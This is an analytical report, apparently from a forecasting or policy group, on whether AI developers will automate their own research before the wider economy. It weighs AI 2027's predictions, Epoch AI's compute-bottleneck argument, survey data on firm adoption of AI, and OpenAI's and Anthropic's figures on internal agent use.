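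In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. By mid-2025 the best model scored 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while the scenario had predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. If progress continued at 75 per cent of the predicted pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

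These grades are useful but not independent, because the forecasters chose the measures and made many of the estimates themselves. The result also depends on how they combine the measures. In February, averaging the individual predictions gave 75 per cent, but they preferred to average by category so that the many compute predictions would not dominate the result.

### Which parts of the story have come true

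AI 2027 looks right so far that AI would speed up coding before the rest of AI research. It labeled early 2026 "Coding Automation", and coding agents did become far more useful and popular around then. AI was helping much less with the rest of AI research at the start of 2026.

The speed-up is probably smaller than in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. They had not yet seen METR's randomised trial, which found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. *AI 2027* has AI multiplying the speed of research by about 1.9 by the end of 2026. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at AI companies about twice as fast, though Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in April. If coding is half of the research process, doubling its speed gives a multiplier of only 1.33,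 which is less than OpenBrain had at the beginning of 2026. The true figure could be higher, because agents now do more than write code, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

No real company has the large lead that OpenBrain has in the scenario. The February grading estimated the gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months, not the scenario's 3 to 9. This matters more for internal deployment than most of the other errors, because OpenBrain can withhold Agent-2 only while its rivals have nothing as good to sell. When sales are strong, a company also gives up more revenue by holding a model back. One of the forecasters later wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

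Anthropic began using a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, internally on 24 February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not put it on general sale. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's customers hear nothing definite about Agent-2 for six months. In their August grading, the forecasters began to estimate the benefits of internal and public models separately instead of using a single figure for both.

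Secrecy has not gone as far as in the story. OpenAI publishes figures on how well its agents do research tasks, which OpenBrain would never do. The public has also paid less attention to AI than the scenario predicted. The survey the forecasters used to track this showed no increase, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls it their biggest error, although they suspect they picked a poor measure. If the measure was sound, a company might not need to hide very much, because it could announce a powerful model without many people outside the industry noticing.

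The most important prediction, that a company will keep its best research agent off the market for half a year or more, is not due until January 2027. If events move at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025, that point would come between about March and October 2027.

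## Epoch AI's counter-argument: broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs, in plain view, before it can do the whole of a researcher's job. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* predict the opposite order, with AI research automated first and the rest of the economy later. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work, and that the economy could then grow perhaps ten times as fast as it does today, but they don't think research will be the main way to reach that point.

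Epoch AI argues that R&D is worth less than people suppose, that research needs skills that would also let AI automate most other jobs, and that AI research would run short of chips for experiments. Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

### How much R&D is worth

Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes around 0.2 percentage points of that to R&D funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public R&D, which has a much smaller budget but probably benefits more people. Together, private and public R&D account for about 20 per cent of the growth. Roughly half came from capital (more and better equipment for each worker), and much of the rest came from practice, better management and the spread of know-how.

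The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and it spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. So if AI can replace labour, replacing it across the economy would bring far larger gains than replacing it in R&D alone. A company that does R&D also keeps only part of the benefit, which weakens its reason to use AI that way. Erdil and Barnett accept that these figures may understate the importance of R&D. But even if R&D explained all the growth that extra capital and labour do not, a 1 per cent increase in R&D spending would raise output only about half as much as a 1 per cent increase in labour.

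This is fairly convincing as a forecast of where AI will create most economic value. But a developer decides how to use its agents based on its own returns, not the value of R&D to society. It compares what it could earn by selling an hour of chip time with what that hour would add to its next model. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and its products, so the economy-wide five-to-one ratio of capital to R&D is a poor guide to this industry. A developer can also keep a better training method secret for a while and use it in its own models at once, so it probably captures more of the benefit of its R&D than most firms do. And AI research is such a small part of the economy that a developer could automate all of it while nearly all the value of AI came from other work.

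### What a researcher's job requires

Erdil and Barnett argue that research takes many abilities besides reasoning. They think many people expect AI to automate research early because they picture it as mostly reasoning, which AI already does well. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US survey of what occupations involve, and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six, including one of the five most important. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and concluded that much of the work needed physical presence or an ability to act independently on a computer. To do all of a researcher's work, an AI would have to run long projects, work with colleagues and operate ordinary software. By then, they argue, AI would probably have automated many routine jobs.

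Medical research is a poor guide to AI research because, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, AI research can be done entirely on a computer. It requires no laboratory work, but it still requires long projects, teamwork and computer use. An agent with those skills could also do many other remote jobs, so this part of Epoch's argument still holds.

But an agent that could do a job may not be doing it yet, because ordinary firms have so far faced considerable obstacles to adopting AI. For broad automation to come first, as Erdil and Barnett predict, AI would have to become good enough for routine jobs well before it was good enough for research, and firms would have to adopt it in the meantime.

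AI's skills may also be too uneven for broad automation to come first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and think an acceleration in "narrow" abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow abilities are those used in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the wider economy hardly changed, almost the reverse of what Erdil and Barnett expect. This acceleration might not last, though, because code that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

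### Why experiments could hold research back

The argument about chips is the most important of the three for internal deployment. Erdil and Barnett argue that research effort and experiment compute are complements, so adding one helps much less without adding the other. A developer with a million agents and no extra chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. It would need more chips, and AI could speed up their production only if firms throughout the supply chain adopted it.

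Their evidence is indirect, as they admit. Among the software fields they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter but doesn't show how much. They also note that decades of better programming tools have not made science as a whole advance dramatically faster. For a numerical estimate, they borrow the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7.

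This elasticity measures how readily a company swaps one input for another. Suppose chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers. If the company responds by using 0.7 per cent more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 0.7. Economists often combine two inputs using a CES production function, where CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". It is a kind of average that, when the elasticity is below 1, depends mostly on whichever input is scarcer:

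pace of progress = (½C^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is experiment compute, E is research effort, and σ is the elasticity. C and E are measured relative to today, so today's pace is 1. The two halves are weights, set equal only for illustration.

With an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. If research effort rises tenfold and compute stays fixed, E^ρ falls from 1 to 0.37. The average of 1 and 0.37 is about 0.69, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives a research pace 2.4 times its original level. As effort grows without limit, E^ρ approaches zero and the average approaches ½, so without more compute, no number of agents could raise the pace above about 5 times its original level.

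A fivefold speed-up would still be dramatic, and it is the progress multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a company with superhuman coders. But ideas get harder to find, so the pace would fall again if compute stayed fixed. Erdil and Barnett think the feedback loop would fade before it made algorithms even ten times as efficient.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With compute fixed and equal weights, the formula gives:

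| Elasticity | Twice the effort | Ten times the effort | A million times the effort | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 250,000 | None |

The ceiling disappears at an elasticity of 1, because ρ is then no longer negative and extra effort always adds something.

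The ceiling also depends on the weights in the formula. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes about two thirds of a leading developer's research spending. If compute's weight in the formula is also two thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 falls from 5 to 2.6.

Even without a ceiling, the feedback loop might not sustain itself. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research input must more than double the efficiency of the algorithms. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which used published papers to measure research input, met this condition in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. When they then assumed an elasticity of 1 and held compute fixed, the estimates fell by a factor of three and none met it.

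### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so they measured how far each company's ratio of research compute to staff rose in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

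They then tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher, even though computing is cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

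The data cannot show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI, that research compute was always a third of training compute. Later estimates suggest that OpenAI spent far more on experiments than on final training runs in 2024. A wrong but constant ratio would have little effect on the results, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

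Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They propose that developers randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to estimate the weights but would be of little use for estimating the elasticity. As the table shows, doubling research effort gives a pace of 1.38 at an elasticity of 0.7 and 1.41 at an elasticity of 1, a difference no manager could detect. The difference becomes large only with increases far beyond any that managers have seen.

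The newest model leaves the question open. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran 200,000 simulations of the feedback loop and got a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of them, but warns against reading this as a probability. The model uses an elasticity of 0.61, but for a different trade-off, between the research tasks that agents do and those that people do. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out any shortage of experiment compute. Adding one would presumably lower the 49 per cent.

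Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research effort increases with each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. For acceleration to become self-sustaining, they estimate that each point would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI after models had improved by 16 points, which comes to 9 per cent per point. This is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the researchers do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

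### Whether better researchers would need fewer chips

Aschenbrenner had already accepted that research effort and experiment compute are complements, and called this probably the most important bottleneck. He argued that automated researchers could still use compute at least ten times as efficiently by checking code for bugs before running it, testing ideas on small models, and predicting many results well enough to skip the experiment. People at AI companies told him that getting experiments right the first time and running only the most informative ones would save between two thirds and nine tenths of the compute on most projects.

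The formula already covers much of this, since taking more care over each experiment is one way to substitute effort for compute. In the formula's terms, Aschenbrenner claims that the ceiling on the speed-up is at least 10. With equal weights and an elasticity of about 0.77, a millionfold increase in effort would make research ten times as fast. An estimate borrowed from manufacturing cannot establish that the elasticity is 0.7 rather than 0.77, so his tenfold speed-up remains possible even if Erdil and Barnett are right that the inputs are complements.

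Agents could also raise the ceiling by reducing the compute needed to train models, because the same chips could then run more experiments. If each experiment needed a tenth of the compute, C would in effect rise tenfold and the ceiling would go from 5 to 50. Tom Davidson relies partly on this point in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that responds to Erdil and Barnett. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

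Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), says much depends here on whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives some reason to doubt that they do. He describes a study that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a very small training run, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Researchers who tested only at the smaller size would have badly underestimated it. However, the study used models far smaller than commercial ones, and Ho calls the evidence shaky. He also thinks automated researchers might find ways round the problem.

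Davidson has good reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimate. Such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while agents could multiply research effort many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. Firms substitute labour for capital more easily when they have time to reorganise, and fast-thinking agents might reorganise a research programme in weeks. Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32 with equal weights. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better algorithms alone will have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

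These objections weaken the case for 0.7 but don't show that the true figure is higher. According to *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers interviewed by Forethought expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck but thought progress might still be 2 to 20 times faster.

The agents also need chips to run on, and Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) argues that a developer must take this compute away from experiments, so it should run no automated researchers until their ideas are better than those of the best people. That goes too far, because an agent with ordinary ideas can still save compute by finding bugs. But the essay quotes a DeepMind researcher who guessed that the Gemini programme would move about five times as fast with ten times the compute. The formula gives only 2.4 times with equal weights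 and an elasticity of 0.7, so this researcher evidently thought compute mattered more than the illustration assumes.

The chip argument therefore still implies a limit on how fast research can go and how long a speed-up can last, but it doesn't rule out internal deployment speeding up research several times over. A shortage of chips also gives a developer a reason to sell its agents, because the revenue pays for the chips its researchers lack. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, in which better models bring in money that buys the compute to produce still better models.

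### A "diffuse and salient" takeoff

Erdil and Barnett predict that AI takeoff, the period in which AI begins to transform the world, will be "diffuse and salient". They expect automation to spread through a large part of the economy instead of staying mostly in research, and most people to notice it, for example because AI displaces workers on a large scale. They also expect several disruptive waves of automation, and a profound shift in public opinion, before AI dramatically speeds up science or economic growth. Voters and governments would have a warning that they don't get in *AI 2027*.

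Two observations would support Erdil and Barnett's claim that broad automation comes first. One is AI taking over much of the work in many unrelated occupations while algorithms keep improving at their usual rate. The other is progress at the leading developers slowing whenever their supply of chips stops growing. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a year in which the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability fell several times faster than before, while most occupations had barely changed. A collapse in programming jobs alone would not show which side is right, since *AI 2027* also predicts turmoil in that market before research speeds up most sharply.

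Employment figures are public, but the rate of algorithmic progress at the leading developers is mostly private. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the biggest gaps in the evidence, along with how each company divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running its own agents. They think companies could feasibly publish this information.

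## How ordinary firms adopt AI agents and what slows them

Erdil and Barnett's forecast of broad automation depends on ordinary firms adopting capable agents soon after they go on sale. Before a firm benefits from an agent, someone has to think of a use for it, get a budget for it and satisfy the security and legal teams. Staff then have to connect it to the firm's files and software, explain to it how the firm works and check its work. To gain much, the firm may also have to change who does what. The case for internal deployment assumes that an AI developer can skip most of these steps.

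### How far adoption has got

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the Bureau's results, shows that the share rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 per cent at the start of November 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of points each year, half of American employers would be using AI in early 2030. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes that an executive order led the Bureau to reword its question in October to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". The share had already reached 24.6 per cent under the old wording, so the change can't explain the growth.

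European figures are mostly higher. In Germany, 37 per cent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2026, up from 26 per cent a year earlier, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) from Destatis, the national statistics office. In Finland, the share rose 17 points in a year to 55 per cent, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). For the EU as a whole, the European Data Portal gives 7.7 per cent in 2021 and 20.0 per cent in 2025.

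The American survey's average is lower partly because it includes very small firms. Among firms with about 250 employees or more, Willison calculates a recent average of 41 per cent for the United States, while Knauth's *Deutsche Firmen nutzen KI immer häufiger* (2026), a news report on the German survey, gives 73 per cent. This gap probably comes more from differences in the survey questions than from differences between the firms, so the growth within each country is more informative than the level.

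All these figures count a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. These answers are managers' impressions rather than payroll records, and they predate most of the 2026 improvement in agents.

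Firms hand over whole tasks to AI even less often. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly a tenth of those asked. Some 18 per cent of firms used AI, and these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Most firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, usually including sales and marketing, and two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

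*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports on a survey of small and medium-sized European companies about AI and "algorithmic management", software that helps managers organise work. Forty-two per cent of the companies used such tools, mostly in a limited and experimental way, and only 2 per cent fully automated decisions.

Developers' own data show more delegation, but cover only people who already use their products. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) compared conversations in its chat products with sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. People who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds in chat, but gave Claude Code a single instruction. Across all kinds of work, about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products came from people delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude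 Code. However, Anthropic found in February that collaborative use, in which the model works alongside a person, had risen slightly since November.

Aschenbrenner expected a sudden jump in the economic value of AI once a drop-in worker existed. No such jump is apparent in the American series yet. Businesses have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched those plans. The businesses Bonney and colleagues studied expected the share to reach about 22 per cent by autumn 2026, and it passed that level in August.

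### What slows firms down

Most firms without AI have not got far enough to run into many of the obstacles to adopting it. *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), reports that nearly 90 per cent of workplaces not using AI see no use for it. Some may be right, and others may not know what the tools can do.

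The main barriers to using AI in Eurostat's data are a lack of expertise, worries about data privacy and legal uncertainty, Euronews (2026) reports. According to BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, these answers come only from firms that considered AI and decided against it, which were 11.1 per cent of those covered in 2025. About 70 per cent of that group lacked expertise, which is less than 8 per cent of all firms covered. The frictions below therefore mostly concern firms that have at least looked into using AI.

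An agent that knows nothing about a firm needs a lot of explanation. Claude Code can read a user's files, which probably accounts for some of the difference between it and chat. The difference shrinks but does not disappear when both products run the same model, which led Anthropic to suggest that the product matters more than the model. People who choose a coding agent may also be keener to delegate.

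**Access to data and systems.** German firms that considered AI and decided against it told the statistics office that it might not work with their existing equipment and software, according to Knauth. Some firms may have no suitable system to connect. Statistics Finland found that only 59 per cent of enterprises had software for managing customer relationships. At the rest, an agent might have to piece together a customer's history from whatever emails and spreadsheets the firm had kept.

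The nearest measure of security review is concern about data protection, which appears in both the German and the EU-wide results. These surveys count firms that gave up on AI. They don't show how many months a review took at firms that went ahead, which would be more useful for comparing them with an AI developer.

**Legal liability.** The same German firms were unsure of the legal consequences of using AI. Agents that act without approval add to this uncertainty, since a firm can't easily hold an employee responsible for an agent's decision.

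Firms still need to check an AI tool's output even if the tool did well in its developer's tests. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a tool from the medical-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool performed far worse in hospitals than in internal tests.

**Redesigning work.** Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the model. A drop-in AI worker was supposed to spare firms this effort. These companies are Anthropic's customers and probably more enthusiastic than most, so other firms may find the change harder.

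Cost deters some firms from adopting AI, but formal purchasing rules don't seem to be decisive. Large firms tend to have the most elaborate rules, yet they are the most likely to use AI. However, they also have more departments, and use by one department is enough to count the whole firm as a user. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that some employees use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it.

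Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 per cent. Many employees may therefore see little reason to resist AI yet. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and found that people early in their careers worried most about losing their jobs, while those who delegated most were the most optimistic. Because it covered only users, the survey is weak evidence about people who refuse to use Claude.

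### Which frictions a developer avoids

The table adds scarce compute to these eight frictions and compares a frontier developer's research teams with an ordinary firm. The answers are judgements, and the best evidence for them comes from one company, Anthropic.

| Friction | Inside a frontier developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Reduced | Much of the work is already in code and text, but staff don't write everything down |
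| Access to data and systems | Reduced | The company controls its own tools, but has good reason to restrict some permissions |
| Security review | Reduced | It has no outside supplier to vet, but an agent could damage or leak very valuable systems |
| Legal liability | Reduced | A failed experiment rarely harms a customer |
| Checking the output | The same | Someone still has to decide whether a result is right |
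| Redesigning work | Reduced | Staff know the technology and can change their routines quickly |
| Procurement | Absent | The company already owns the model |
| Staff resistance | Reduced | Most staff chose to work on AI, but agents may threaten their jobs too |
| Scarce compute | The same | Agents compete with experiments and customers for chips |

Anthropic has overcome many of the obstacles that hold other firms back. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to follow employees over time, and shows that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, and its sales and contract staff were also getting more done. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in reporting such results,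 and hours of agent activity do not measure useful work.

These records also show why checking belongs in the "same" category. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

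A company in this position can make agents wait for review or accept more of their work unread. In response, Anthropic's employees have built tools to monitor the agents, which helps but is extra work. In research, it can be hard to check whether an agent has drawn the right conclusion from an experiment, and a mistake can waste the chips used for the next experiment.

Compute is scarce for both ordinary firms and AI developers. Ordinary firms worry about the price of running agents, while developers pay no retail price for their own models but have to secure enough chips to run them.

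Security review could also become a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. The 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview was a short delay, but Anthropic chose that length. A developer that tested for longer, or gave its agents fewer permissions, would lose some of its advantage over ordinary firms.

### Does human change set the pace of AI research too?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the speed at which AI improves. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

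They want to ease such bottlenecks. They would ask whether drug testing could safely be made faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also reject the view that superintelligence will simply remove the obstacles, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics.

The figures on ordinary firms fit this position well. Business use of AI has grown steadily while the models have improved much faster, and most firms that use AI still use it for only a few kinds of work. However, the models' limitations may explain part of the slow adoption. Few firms, even well-organised ones, would hand over a whole job to an agent that needed constant correction.

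The position concerns how fast society changes and does not settle what happens inside an AI company. Kapoor and colleagues treat the automation of AI research as a separate question that they want to measure. They doubt mainly that agents are capable enough. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. If agents closed that gap, AI research could still speed up ahead of the wider economy, as Aschenbrenner expected.

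Still, a research team faces some of the same limits as other organisations, because its members have to agree on priorities, share chips and decide which results to believe. Anthropic's experience suggests that human attention is already a serious constraint. It is hard to say how serious, because the 80 per cent figure is a share of delays, not of research time, so it cannot be used directly in Amdahl's law.

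The timescales are very different, though, because an AI company can change its approval rules in an afternoon, while a drug company cannot decide to skip its clinical trials. The AI company can also move staff between teams or stop requiring a person to read certain kinds of output. The need for human and organisational change probably slows AI research, but much less than it slows medicine. A developer that wanted to go faster could remove many of the limits itself, including some that exist for good reasons.

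### Software companies may be nearly as fast

Economy-wide averages of AI use exaggerate an AI developer's lead over the firms most like it. In Finland, 96 per cent of enterprises in publishing, content production and information technology services used AI in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use among very large American firms in information, professional services and finance at 50 to 60 per cent at the start of that year. People in computing and mathematical jobs make up about 30 per cent of the users Anthropic surveyed, compared with 4 per cent of American employment.

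A software company shares many of an AI developer's advantages in adopting agents. Its work is already in code, its staff can connect an agent to their tools, and automated tests catch some of the agent's mistakes. It still has to buy access to the model and decide whether to trust an outside supplier with its code, but neither has to take long.

The evidence on how much these firms delegate to agents is weaker. Official surveys count a company as a user whether one person uses a chatbot once a fortnight or agents write nearly all the code. Their published results include no equivalent of Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour. If a good sample of outside software companies reported similar ratios within weeks of a model's release, that would suggest agents are easy to adopt in software work generally, not just at the company that built the model.

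That would weaken one part of the case for internal deployment, but much of it would hold. A developer would still have its newest model first and would use it to improve the next one, whereas most software companies would use their agents to improve products such as accounting packages or games. Rival AI developers are the exception, because they do the same research with the same low friction. Once a strong agent goes on sale, they could use it to catch up, if its terms of use allowed them to.

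## OpenAI in 2026: agents in the research organisation

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on how its researchers use AI agents, the first on 6 September and the second on 18 November. They are useful because they cover both how much people used the agents and how often the agents finished their work. However, OpenAI chose the measures and did the analysis itself, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

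OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures on agent use cover most, but not all, of these people's work with coding agents.

### From $14 to $2,400 a day

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. In late March, median use was worth about $14 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. By mid-August it had passed $600, doubling about every four weeks. In October it was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

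| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, and the total includes subagents, which other agents start to help them. A researcher who kept three agents running for the whole workday would reach about that figure, regardless of what the agents accomplished.

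Between August and October, the value of the median researcher's use quadrupled, while average running time rose only 1.8-fold. An hour of agent time seems to have become about twice as expensive, though this estimate is rough because it compares a median with an average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave several reasons for the rise, including a shift to more expensive models. The dollar figures therefore exaggerate how much more work researchers handed over.

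At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use about $600,000 of agent time in a working year. Few ordinary firms would pay that much for each employee. OpenAI does not pay the list price, but it gives up whatever it could have earned by selling that capacity to customers.

### Why the start was slow

OpenAI's researchers faced few of the obstacles that slow ordinary firms, but most of them still made little use of agents for the first few months of the year. Either adopting agents inside an AI company is harder than proponents of internal deployment assume, or the agents were not good enough yet.

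Weak agents probably explain most of the delay. The researchers had the same employer and much the same jobs in August as in January, but they had far better agents. The Decoder reports that token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July. Willison said that 2026 was the year agent-based programming took off at OpenAI, as it was for almost everyone else. The shared timing is consistent with better models causing the change, since customers could soon use most of the same ones. It also suggests that OpenAI's researchers got only a small head start from working where the agents were made.

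In March, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that staff now managed groups of agents instead of spending their time editing code. According to Hvylya's account of the interview, Pachocki had refused to use even autocomplete until the latest models changed his mind.

His description could be consistent with a median of $14 a day, because an agent can do a lot of coding for that amount. At GPT-5's price and typical token use, $14 would pay for somewhere between one and 14 software tasks that each take a person an hour. Newer models may have cost more per task, but a researcher could still have stopped writing most code by hand while spending very little by later standards.

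Agent use is still very uneven. In both August and October, the researcher at the 90th percentile used agents roughly ten times as much as the median researcher. Some of the gap must come from differences between jobs, since a manager has less code to write than an engineer. The rest presumably comes from skill and habit, which a better model would not change quickly. Agent use also grew faster in the research organisation than in OpenAI's other teams. Because those teams work for the same company, the difference modestly supports the idea that AI research suits agents especially well.

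Once the agents were good enough, the median rose about fortyfold in five months. The share of American businesses using AI for anything rose by less than 8 percentage points over a year. These figures measure different things, but friction at OpenAI looks low by comparison. A lag of a few months would still matter in a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's progress multiplier goes from 3 to 10 between January and June 2027. OpenBrain's staff would have very little time to learn what each new agent was good for.

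### Which tasks the agents finish

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions and judge whether each task succeeded. The report groups tasks by how long a person would need for them and leaves out those whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excludes many of the more open-ended tasks, because checking whether a program runs is much easier than checking whether someone has drawn the right conclusion from an experiment.

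The November report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, and success rates varied widely by task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers had at first requested only the second kind of task and then switched 39 per cent of their requests to monitoring, the overall success rate would have risen from 25 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. The real change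 was surely less extreme, and the models did get better. But OpenAI had already found that monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August, so some of the doubling probably came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

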